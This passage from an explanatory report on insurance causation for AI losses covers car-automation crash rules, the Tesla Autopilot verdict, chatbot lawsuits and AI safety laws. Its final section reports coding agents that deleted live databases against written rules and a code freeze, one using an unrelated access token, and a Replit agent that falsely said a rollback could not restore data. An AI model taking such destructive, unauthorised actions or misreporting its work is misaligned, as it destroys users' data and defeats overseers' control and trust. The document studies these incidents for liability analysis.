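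For everything else, the rule requires a report if the system was involved, whether or not it caused the crash. If a drunk driver hits a stationary robotaxi from behind and a passenger goes to hospital, the robotaxi's operator must report it, just as it would if the robotaxi had run a red light. The rule also requires a report when a driver switches off a Level 2 system and swerves into a tree 25 seconds later. In Texas, a Tesla driver crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That crash would be reportable if Autopilot had been on at any point in the previous 30 seconds, even if it did nothing to cause the death.

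The 30-second window includes crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. These would not be counted if the rule covered only the moment of impact. In the Florida crash that led to the Miami trial, Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact. At 62 mph, the car covered only about 150 feet in that time, compared with about half a mile in 30 seconds. NHTSA also counts a system as engaged if the driver tried to turn it on during the window but it did not activate.

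Any such limit will also miss some cases, such as when a system hands control to an inattentive driver 40 seconds before a crash. But people can apply it, just as they can apply the 25-mile radius in the pandemic policies.

NHTSA can tolerate many irrelevant reports because it uses them only to choose which crashes to investigate. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (March 2026) estimates that each report takes a company about two hours, but an insurance exclusion with the same wording as the reporting requirement could cost a policyholder the whole claim.

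In the notice, NHTSA asked for permission to collect reports for three more years and left the 30-second window unchanged. It expects about 3,700 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and 5,400 for automated driving systems, and calls the first figure a high-end estimate. The 2025 version had already dropped some requirements, including duplicate reports of the same crash by several companies. Consumer Reports objected that it did little about companies that fail to report. NHTSA says that under earlier versions, some companies that did report misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and others did the reverse.

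A time window would be harder to use for an AI agent in an office or warehouse. It can separate some Level 2 crashes from others because drivers turn those systems on and off, but a robotaxi's system is on for the whole ride, and an agent that works around the clock is always on. Suppose a policy excluded any loss within 24 hours of an AI system changing the company's records. If the food distributor's agent updated the stock list every few minutes, the exclusion would apply even to damage from a burst pipe that had nothing to do with the agent. It might also miss losses the agent did cause, because a wrong entry in the accounts can take months to lead to a loss.

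### Paying first in Britain

The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a causal link. Under section 2, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident "when driving itself" on a British road or in another public place, its insurer is liable for the resulting damage. Under section 8, "caused" includes "partly caused", and a vehicle is driving itself if it is in a mode in which no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it.

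Suppose an automated car brakes too late when a van driver pulls out without looking, and the car's passenger suffers injuries worth £300,000. The passenger only has to show that the car was driving itself and was at least part of the cause, not that the software was defective or how much the van driver contributed. The car's insurer pays the £300,000 and can then claim under section 5 against anyone else who was liable to the passenger, which might include the van driver and the carmaker.

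The insurer pays less if the injured person was partly to blame. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to that person negligently letting the car drive itself when this was not appropriate. A policy can also limit cover for an insured person who makes prohibited changes to the software or fails to install an update that they know, or ought to know, is critical to safety. The insurer cannot otherwise contract out of the liability, so it could not exclude accidents "in any way involving" AI.

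This arrangement makes the definition of "driving itself" less important to most victims. British drivers must already have insurance for injuries they cause to others, so if a car hits a pedestrian, the same insurer will usually face the claim whether the person or the software was driving. A claim against a human driver does, however, require proof of negligence. The pedestrian can be paid even if the insurer and the carmaker then spend years arguing over the software.

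The definition matters much more to the person behind the wheel. Drivers who crash through their own carelessness can't claim for their injuries under their own liability cover, but the 2018 Act lets the person behind the wheel claim if the car was driving itself. An insurer that pays a claim and wants to recover the money from the carmaker still has to prove that the carmaker was liable, and may decide that a small claim isn't worth the expense.

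Under the 2018 Act, the transport secretary was to keep a list of vehicles that could safely drive themselves. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a fuller system of authorisation. Before authorising a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. Courts can look up whether a car qualifies, which is much easier than deciding whether software is "artificial intelligence". Each authorised vehicle has a company that answers for how it drives. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead people into thinking a vehicle can drive itself. The government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so the causal test has had little practical use.

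An AI insurance policy could borrow the British test of whether a system needs monitoring. Under that test, the distributor's agent was not acting by itself, because the process required a manager to approve each disposal. The manager's failure to read the list doesn't matter, since the test depends on whether the system needs monitoring, not on whether anyone was paying attention. The test is easy to apply, but it gives software companies a reason to say that a person must review everything, however unrealistic that is. Officials authorise self-driving cars, which reduces this problem, but no official does the same for office software.

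Paying first also requires somebody who must pay. Ordinarily this is the property insurer, which pays for the destroyed food and can then pursue the maker of the date tool. An AI exclusion removes that first payer. If the distributor also had a specialist AI policy, the two insurers could agree in advance to pay £1 million each and settle their shares later. The distributor could then restock its warehouse while the insurers disputed the cause.

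### Benavides v Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The car's cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing near it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

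McGee told the emergency operator he had been looking down. He later accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records these admissions, but also a good deal of evidence against Tesla. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn McGee of them or brake. According to Tesla's manual, drivers should use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this road.

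In three months of owning the car, McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car in park, and started again with Autopilot back on. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash.

The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Tesla had not confined Autopilot to suitable roads, had not monitored drivers with a camera, and had not made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. They also alleged that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car was a legal cause of the harm and, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett notes, that McGee's negligence was a concurrent cause. The jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee.

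Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee was the only cause. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and his hands had been on the wheel for at least 20 seconds, so in the final moments "the car wasn't driving itself". Tesla also said that no car sold in 2019 could have stopped in those conditions, and that the detections came from a "shadow mode" that only gathered data for future features and could not control the brakes.

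Tesla's argument is strong on braking, because one of the plaintiffs' experts had never concluded that the emergency brake should have activated. It is weaker on driver monitoring, because Tesla's system had repeatedly recorded that the driver, McGee, was not paying attention and kept letting him use Autopilot again. But a stricter system might not have prevented the crash. Another of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. The crash would almost certainly not have happened if McGee had not been distracted, but nobody can be as confident about what he would have done in a car without the alleged defects.

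Tesla argued that the car wasn't driving itself. In Britain, that would have put the crash outside the 2018 Act, since a driver must always monitor Autopilot. In Florida, the argument did not settle the case, because the jury had to decide whether the product's design was defective and contributed to the harm. The American reporting rule did not exist in 2019, but its present wording would plainly cover the crash.

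### The missing recording

The trial also involved a dispute over the car's data. Electrek (2025), in an account critical of Tesla, reports from the trial transcript that within about three minutes of the crash, the car uploaded a file of video and other data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. The police and the plaintiffs spent years trying to obtain this "collision snapshot". The Washington Post reported that a hacker who had long studied Autopilot computers was confident he could find it. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that he was given a copy of the contents of the car's computer and found the data within minutes.

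Tesla's lawyer called its handling of the data "clumsy" and denied that it was intentional. Tesla wants a new trial partly because, according to its motion, the judge let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the episode showed "consciousness of guilt" despite having found no bad faith and no harm to their case.

Whoever was right, the parties argued for years despite having a good recorder, because one of them controlled the recording. A policyholder or insurer that needs an AI developer's records could be in the same position, and few will be able to get them through a hacker. The contract should therefore give both sides access to a copy that neither can alter.

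### What 33% was worth

The jury awarded $329 million, according to CBT News. This included $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla, and $129 million in compensation, of which Tesla owed only its own share. The table combines these figures with the breakdown in Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

| Part of the award | Jury's figure | Tesla's portion | Tesla owes |
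|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | 33% | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | 33% | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | All | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | | $242.6 million |

Each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla added $1.29 million to the compensation it owed. McGee's share came to about $86 million, but he had already settled separately with the plaintiffs. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, which the jury did not divide.

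In the pandemic case, the UK Supreme Court found no rational way to weigh one group of causes against another. Juries routinely produce percentages like these, and they can do so partly because they are comparing blame. The Miami jury compared Tesla's choices as a designer with McGee's conduct as a driver. It did not have to measure how much of the crash the software had physically caused, or explain why it chose 33% and not 20% or 50%. An insurance policy that paid in proportion to an AI system's share of a loss would need to define what the share measures. A comparison of blame would have to involve the people who built or used the model, because a model cannot be negligent.

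In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million, which would bring the total to $170 million.

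A trade association for insurers also joined the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues that such verdicts will make manufacturers abandon new safety features, because a company that adds one may face liability for not adding more. This concern is fair for the braking claim, but less so for a system whose maker knew that a driver was misusing it. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

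Few cases end with a jury assigning percentages of fault. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) describes the verdict as a departure from earlier cases in which Tesla had successfully blamed drivers. Since then, Tesla has settled several claims. The most recent concerned a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver. The terms are confidential, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Insurers therefore have very few public decisions to help them estimate how a jury would divide fault between a person and a machine.

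### A recorder, a mode and a moment

All these tests rely on features of cars that most other AI products lack. A car records what its systems are doing, second by second. Autopilot is either on or off, apart from unclear cases such as a driver pressing the accelerator. And a crash happens at a definite time and place, so investigators know which seconds of the recording to examine.

An AI agent in a company's systems can leave a detailed log of its actions, if somebody has arranged to keep one, and deleting a database is nearly as distinct an event as a car crash. It is harder to tell whether the agent was acting by itself, because a person may have approved some of its steps, set a general rule for others and ignored the rest.

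Office software that helps people write or calculate often has no separate mode. An engineer might accept a formula that an AI assistant suggested, change one term and paste the result into a spreadsheet that colleagues use for a year. If a beam turns out to be too weak, the file may not show which parts of the formula came from the assistant, and there is no obvious moment from which to count back 30 seconds.

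A chatbot can keep a complete record of what it wrote and when. But if a user acts on its advice weeks later, after talking to friends and reading other things, the record will end well before the harm.

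## Chatbot lawsuits: harm that passes through a person's decision

When a chatbot only writes text, someone has to act on its words before harm occurs, so the company behind it can argue that this person's decision was the real cause. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal had little trouble deciding such a case, in which the loss was part of an air fare. American courts now face much harder cases, in which families allege that conversations with chatbots led to suicides.

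### The bereavement fare

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and a link in the same answer led to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions and applied for a partial refund six days after the first booking. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay the refund.

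In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the dispute as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted each of these points. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not, so Moffatt's failure to follow the chatbot's link did not defeat the claim. It also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied.

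The award was C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total the tribunal used.) That measure is appropriate if Moffatt would have claimed the discount before flying had the chatbot given the correct rule. If Moffatt would have stayed at home instead, the loss was the whole fare, less whatever the trip was worth. A but-for test always requires somebody to specify what would have happened otherwise. The choice mattered little in a claim this small, but the parties would fight over it in a larger one.

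Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the submission "remarkable". It rejected the argument in a few sentences, holding that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for the information it gave.

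Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, which might have been a language model or a set of scripted answers. The tribunal did not need to know, since the airline was equally responsible for a static page. The decision therefore contains no finding that AI was involved, and an insurer could not have relied on it to apply an AI exclusion. The case still regularly appears as an example of an AI loss, including in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to reconstruct such losses for insurers.

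*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is also a weak precedent. Within days, the law professor Steve Hedley pointed out that it was a low-level decision and "only rather superficially analyzed", though he expected many similar disputes (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

### When a choice breaks the chain

Moffatt chose to buy the tickets, and nobody suggested that this choice was an intervening act. In the classic account by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, a later act normally breaks the chain of causation only if it is free, deliberate and informed. Moffatt acted freely and deliberately, but on false information from the party trying to avoid paying. The shift manager in the food distributor's warehouse was in a similar position, at least if he believed the dates were right. A manager who noticed that the dates were wrong and approved the disposal anyway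 would have broken the chain.

Even a free and informed act doesn't always break the chain of causation. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), the House of Lords considered the suicide of a prisoner whom the police knew to be at risk. A doctor had found no mental illness, and the police argued that the prisoner's deliberate act was the cause of his death. The judges held that the act could not break the chain, because the police had a duty to guard against it. But they halved the damages because he was partly responsible for his death.

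The same reasoning applies when the defendant's conduct is careless because of what another person might do. A hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can't excuse itself by saying that the stranger chose to steal. How far this reasoning extends depends on what the defendant could foresee, and courts usually require more to hold a defendant responsible for a stranger's crime than for a customer's mistake.

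Illness can also make an act less than free. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a worker developed severe depression after an accident at his factory and killed himself almost six years later. The House of Lords held the employer liable for the death because it was responsible for the depression that had impaired his judgement. American courts have traditionally been more willing to hold that suicide breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for people in custody and for cases where the defendant caused the mental condition that led to the suicide.

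Many American courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than "remote or trivial" but need not be the only cause. The instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, and the state's Supreme Court has said that the substantial-factor test usually gives the same result as the but-for test.

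The but-for and substantial-factor tests differ mainly in unusual cases. Suppose a chatbot and a builder independently tell a homeowner that a wall isn't load-bearing, and the homeowner would have trusted either one. The homeowner has the wall removed and the ceiling collapses. Neither piece of advice passes the but-for test, because the other would have been enough, but a jury could find that both were substantial factors. Suppose also that another chatbot corrected the address on the email that hired the demolition crew, and that the email would otherwise have bounced. That correction might pass the but-for test, but no sensible jury would call it a substantial factor.

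An insurance policy could use the phrase, and it would screen out trivial involvement better than "in any way involving". But it would not define how much involvement is substantial. Juries can apply it without a definition because they give no reasons for their verdicts. An arbitrator usually has to give reasons, and would have the same trouble weighing causes as the judges in the pandemic case.

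### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people chat with fictional characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations, which the judge had to assume were true at that stage.

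Garcia alleges that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family, left his school basketball team and wrote that he could not go a day without one of the characters, with whom he felt he had fallen in love. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents confiscated his phone, but he found it five days later and exchanged messages with the character moments before his death.

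Her causal theory depends mainly on the app's design. The characters used human mannerisms, and many insisted that they were real people. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. She alleges that these features led a child to treat a program as a person, and that this attachment led to his death. She also alleges a failure to warn, saying she would have stopped him from using the app if she had known of its dangers.

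Before they had to contest the facts, the defendants argued on legal grounds that the First Amendment protected the characters' words, that the app was a service and so fell outside product liability law, and that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. In May 2025 the judge rejected most of these arguments for the time being and dismissed only a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

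The judge applied a Florida rule that a defendant who creates a foreseeable "zone of risk", and can control the risk, has a duty to take precautions. She found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged this duty by claiming that the defendants released the app knowing of its dangers. That finding would help Garcia answer an argument that the suicide was an intervening act, but the order did not rule on that argument.

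The judge also held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". This is but-for reasoning, and it would probably be hard to prove for every defect. For example, app stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children of 12 until August 2024, so an age check that enforced the rating would have let a 14-year-old in. The check would have changed the outcome only if the company had also given teenagers a different product.

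Garcia also sued Google, alleging that the underlying model came from Google and that without its cloud computing the app "wouldn't be a product". The judge found this sufficient, at that stage, for Google to be liable as a component maker. An insurer that excludes loss caused by "the AI system" would have to specify whether it means the app, the model or the chips, since on these allegations all of them were but-for causes.

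*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law professor's post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". This case won't show whether they do, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle it, together with similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided what caused the death, so an insurer asked to contribute to such a settlement would have to investigate the cause itself or agree to contribute without establishing it.

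### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, along with wrongful death and other claims. On the strict liability claims, the parents would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove causation.

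According to the complaint, Adam's use of ChatGPT shifted from homework to conversations about suicidal thoughts over the last seven months of his life. The Daily Journal reports that the family's lawyers call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

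OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said that Adam had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also argued that he had misused the product (Malik, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

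These defences partly undercut each other. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder for the parents to show that Adam would have lived without ChatGPT, but the more ill he was, the less his act looks like a free choice that breaks the chain of causation. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care and that Adam ignored good advice, but also that the system repeatedly detected a danger, which makes it harder to call the death unforeseeable. The misuse defence has a similar weakness, because under product law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee.

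The but-for test is the harder one for the parents to meet. A complete transcript can show what the chatbot and Adam wrote to each other, but not what he would have done if the conversations had ended in the first month or if he had never opened the app. Experts can testify about risk factors, but somebody will have to judge what Adam would have done from what is known about many other people.

Claims about warnings involve the same kind of guess. Charbel Habib, who is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, said "if my son knew that there was a risk ...". Garcia alleged that she herself would have acted on a warning. Both claims are plausible, but grieving parents made them in hindsight, and no record could confirm either.

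*Raine* is now one of a much larger group of lawsuits against OpenAI. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them and stayed them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Five of the eight cases described in the motion concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 suits and said the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33, including Habib's (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

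A central dispute in these cases is still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues in its court filings that the chatbot is a service, according to Focal News. If the company wins that point, the families lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October, in complaints that share long passages and echo the claims Meta settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

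### Denying causation in one court and claiming it in another

A company that takes OpenAI's position in *Raine*, that its chatbot did not cause the death, could have trouble claiming on specialist AI insurance. If it then settles and its policy covers only injury "caused by" an AI system, it has to persuade its insurer that the chatbot did cause the death, and the insurer can cite the company's own court filings against it.

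An AI exclusion has the opposite effect. The company can deny causation in both disputes, but its insurer has a reason to hope the plaintiffs prove it, even though the insurer may be paying for the defence.

A specialist policy can avoid the first problem by covering liability for harm that a claimant *alleges* an AI system caused. Testudo's requirement of "reliance on, or interaction with" AI outputs also partly solves it, because a company can admit that a user talked to its chatbot without admitting that the conversation was harmful. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, but "interaction" suits the suicide cases better because it is hard to say which statement Adam Raine is supposed to have relied on.

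### Crimes against other people

The causal chain is longer when a chatbot user harms somebody else. One woman's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, saying it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This is close to the traditional argument about intervening acts. It is stronger here than in the suicide cases because courts are more reluctant to hold a defendant responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. Much will depend on what the gunman had written to the chatbot.

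Another case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's design fed his delusions, so illness again weakens the argument that he acted freely. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the case while a related one went ahead in a California state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he doubted the state case would resolve everything. Two courts could therefore reach different findings on whether the conversations caused the deaths, so an insurance policy that relies on "a court's finding" should specify which court.

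### Borrowing words from AI safety laws

Legislators have also had to account for human decisions, because many of the disasters they fear involve a person using a model to help build a weapon or attack a power grid. Insurers could easily copy the causal phrases in the resulting laws, but legislators wrote those phrases for different purposes.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, concerned harm "caused or materially enabled" by a very large AI model. The words "materially enabled" deal directly with intervening acts, since a model can enable a crime that a person freely commits. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This is in effect a but-for test for facts, and an arbitrator could apply it by looking for the same facts in a library or a search engine. The test would help little in *Garcia*,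 where the complaint is about the boy's attachment to a character, not about anything he learned.

SB 53, the California law that took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must involve one of a few kinds of model behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. None of the lawsuits described here would come close to meeting this definition on its own. A drafter who borrowed "materially contribute" for a food distributor's policy would need to lower the threshold and apply the phrase to the AI agent's conduct instead of the developer's.

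The phrase is also written for predictions. Developers use it to decide which dangers to plan for, and erring on the side of caution does them little harm. An arbitrator would have to decide after the event whether a particular contribution was material, and "material" is no more helpful for that than "substantial".

New York's RAISE Act has the most interesting history. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 had an explicit rule for harm inflicted by an intervening human actor. Such harm counted against a developer only if three conditions held:

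- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing it about.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- Different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. SB 53 has no separate rule for human actors, so a drafter who wants these conditions should take them from the June 2025 bill.

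They are worth borrowing because they break a vague question into parts on which an expert could give evidence. But the second would be hard to apply to mass-market chatbots. Suppose a design flaw leads one user in a million to harm somebody, and the product has 500 million users. Any one user is extremely unlikely to cause harm, yet the developer should expect about 500 cases. Whether each case is a "probable consequence" depends on whether the arbitrator considers the individual user or the whole user base, and the contract would have to specify which.

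The European Union's AI Act uses the broadest phrase. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or certain other damage. If a hospital's system misreads a scan and a doctor prescribes the wrong treatment as a result, the doctor's decision does not take the incident outside the definition. Providers of high-risk systems have to report once they establish a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. As with the American crash reports, an unnecessary report costs little. (The EU's rules on when a court may presume causation are in a separate law on product liability.)

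| Source | Causal phrase | What an arbitrator would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "caused or materially enabled" | How much help is material, and whether the person could have got it elsewhere |
| SB 53 | "materially contribute" | How large a contribution is material |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 bill | "substantial factor", with a foreseeable act and preventable harm | All three conditions, including whose behaviour had to be probable |
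| EU AI Act | "directly or indirectly" | How far back an indirect cause can lie |

Leung and colleagues propose a definition for insurance, under which an AI system makes a "material contribution" to a loss if its output or actions were "a substantial contributing cause" and more than incidental. They apply this to what the system did in the chain of events, so its presence in the workflow is not enough. They also limit the definition to systems that the policyholder operates, which would exclude a fraudster's deepfake call to an employee. The definition is tidier than any of the statutory phrases, but an arbitrator would still have to decide what counts as "substantial".

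A contract can reduce the uncertainty by stating what happens when a person acts between the system's output and the loss, instead of relying on a causal adjective. For example, it could provide that a person's act does not break the chain of causation if the person relied on the output without knowing it was wrong. That would settle *Moffatt*, and the warehouse manager's case too if approving an unread list counts as reliance. It would not settle *Raine*, because the family's complaint is not mainly about a false statement. For suicide and violent crime, the insurer and its customer would do better to state explicitly in the policy whether it covers those harms and up to what limit.

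## AI agents that deleted company data, and how to prove what the model did

An AI agent that can run commands may destroy a company's data before anyone has read its output. There is usually no intervening act by a customer or manager to argue about, and a log may record the exact command, but the parties can still disagree about the cause. In the two best-known cases, coding agents deleted live databases, and the people affected blamed the design of the surrounding products at least as much as the model.

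### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from an unrelated file to send Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

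The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He blamed Cursor, whose agent had broken written rules against destructive commands, but he thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway's programming interface, or API, carried out the command without requiring confirmation. Crane also wrote that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the database, so they were deleted with it.

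Railway gives a different account. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says it already offered tokens with narrower permissions, but concedes that customers could easily end up with the broadest kind. He also says the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies offsite. PocketOS had its data back by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). An insurer that had valued the claim on Crane's first account would have paid for three months of lost records, when the loss was closer to a few days of disruption.

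Railway accepted that its API had a weakness. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API were immediate. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had used the same command and written on Railway's help forum, "I deleted the wrong one" (*PostgresSQL Volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee replied in a second thread that such deletions were permanent (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). An ordinary mistake made through the API could therefore permanently delete a database, which supports the view that Railway's design was itself a cause of the loss.

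### Replit and the code freeze

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's AI agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that rolling back the database would not restore the data, but he tried it and it worked.

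Lemkin concluded that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

| Possible cause | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
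| Model | Deleted a volume without being asked | Changed live data during a freeze |
| Instructions | The rules against destructive commands were only text | The freeze was only text |
| Permissions | A token meant for web domains could delete live data | An agent in development could reach live data |
| Backup | Seemed to vanish, but Railway recovered the data | Worked, although the agent denied it |
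| Vendor's design | The API had no confirmation step or delay | Development and live databases were not separate |

As in the warehouse case, the but-for test rules out few of the possible causes. A more cautious model, a token with narrower permissions or a delay on deletions would each have saved PocketOS's database. An insurer that paid a claim for the Replit loss and wanted to recover the money would have one obvious company to pursue, because Replit supplied both the agent and the platform. PocketOS's insurer would face Anthropic, Cursor and Railway, each of which could blame the other two.

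In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 deleted data after mistaking a live system for a test one, and backups saved only some of it (Antipov, 2026, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*). In September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *I broke something*). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes that loss to junctions, links that make one folder appear inside another. If the policy excluded AI losses, the insurer would stress that an agent deleted the files, while the customer would stress the role of the junctions.

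### Reconstructing the system, not just the event

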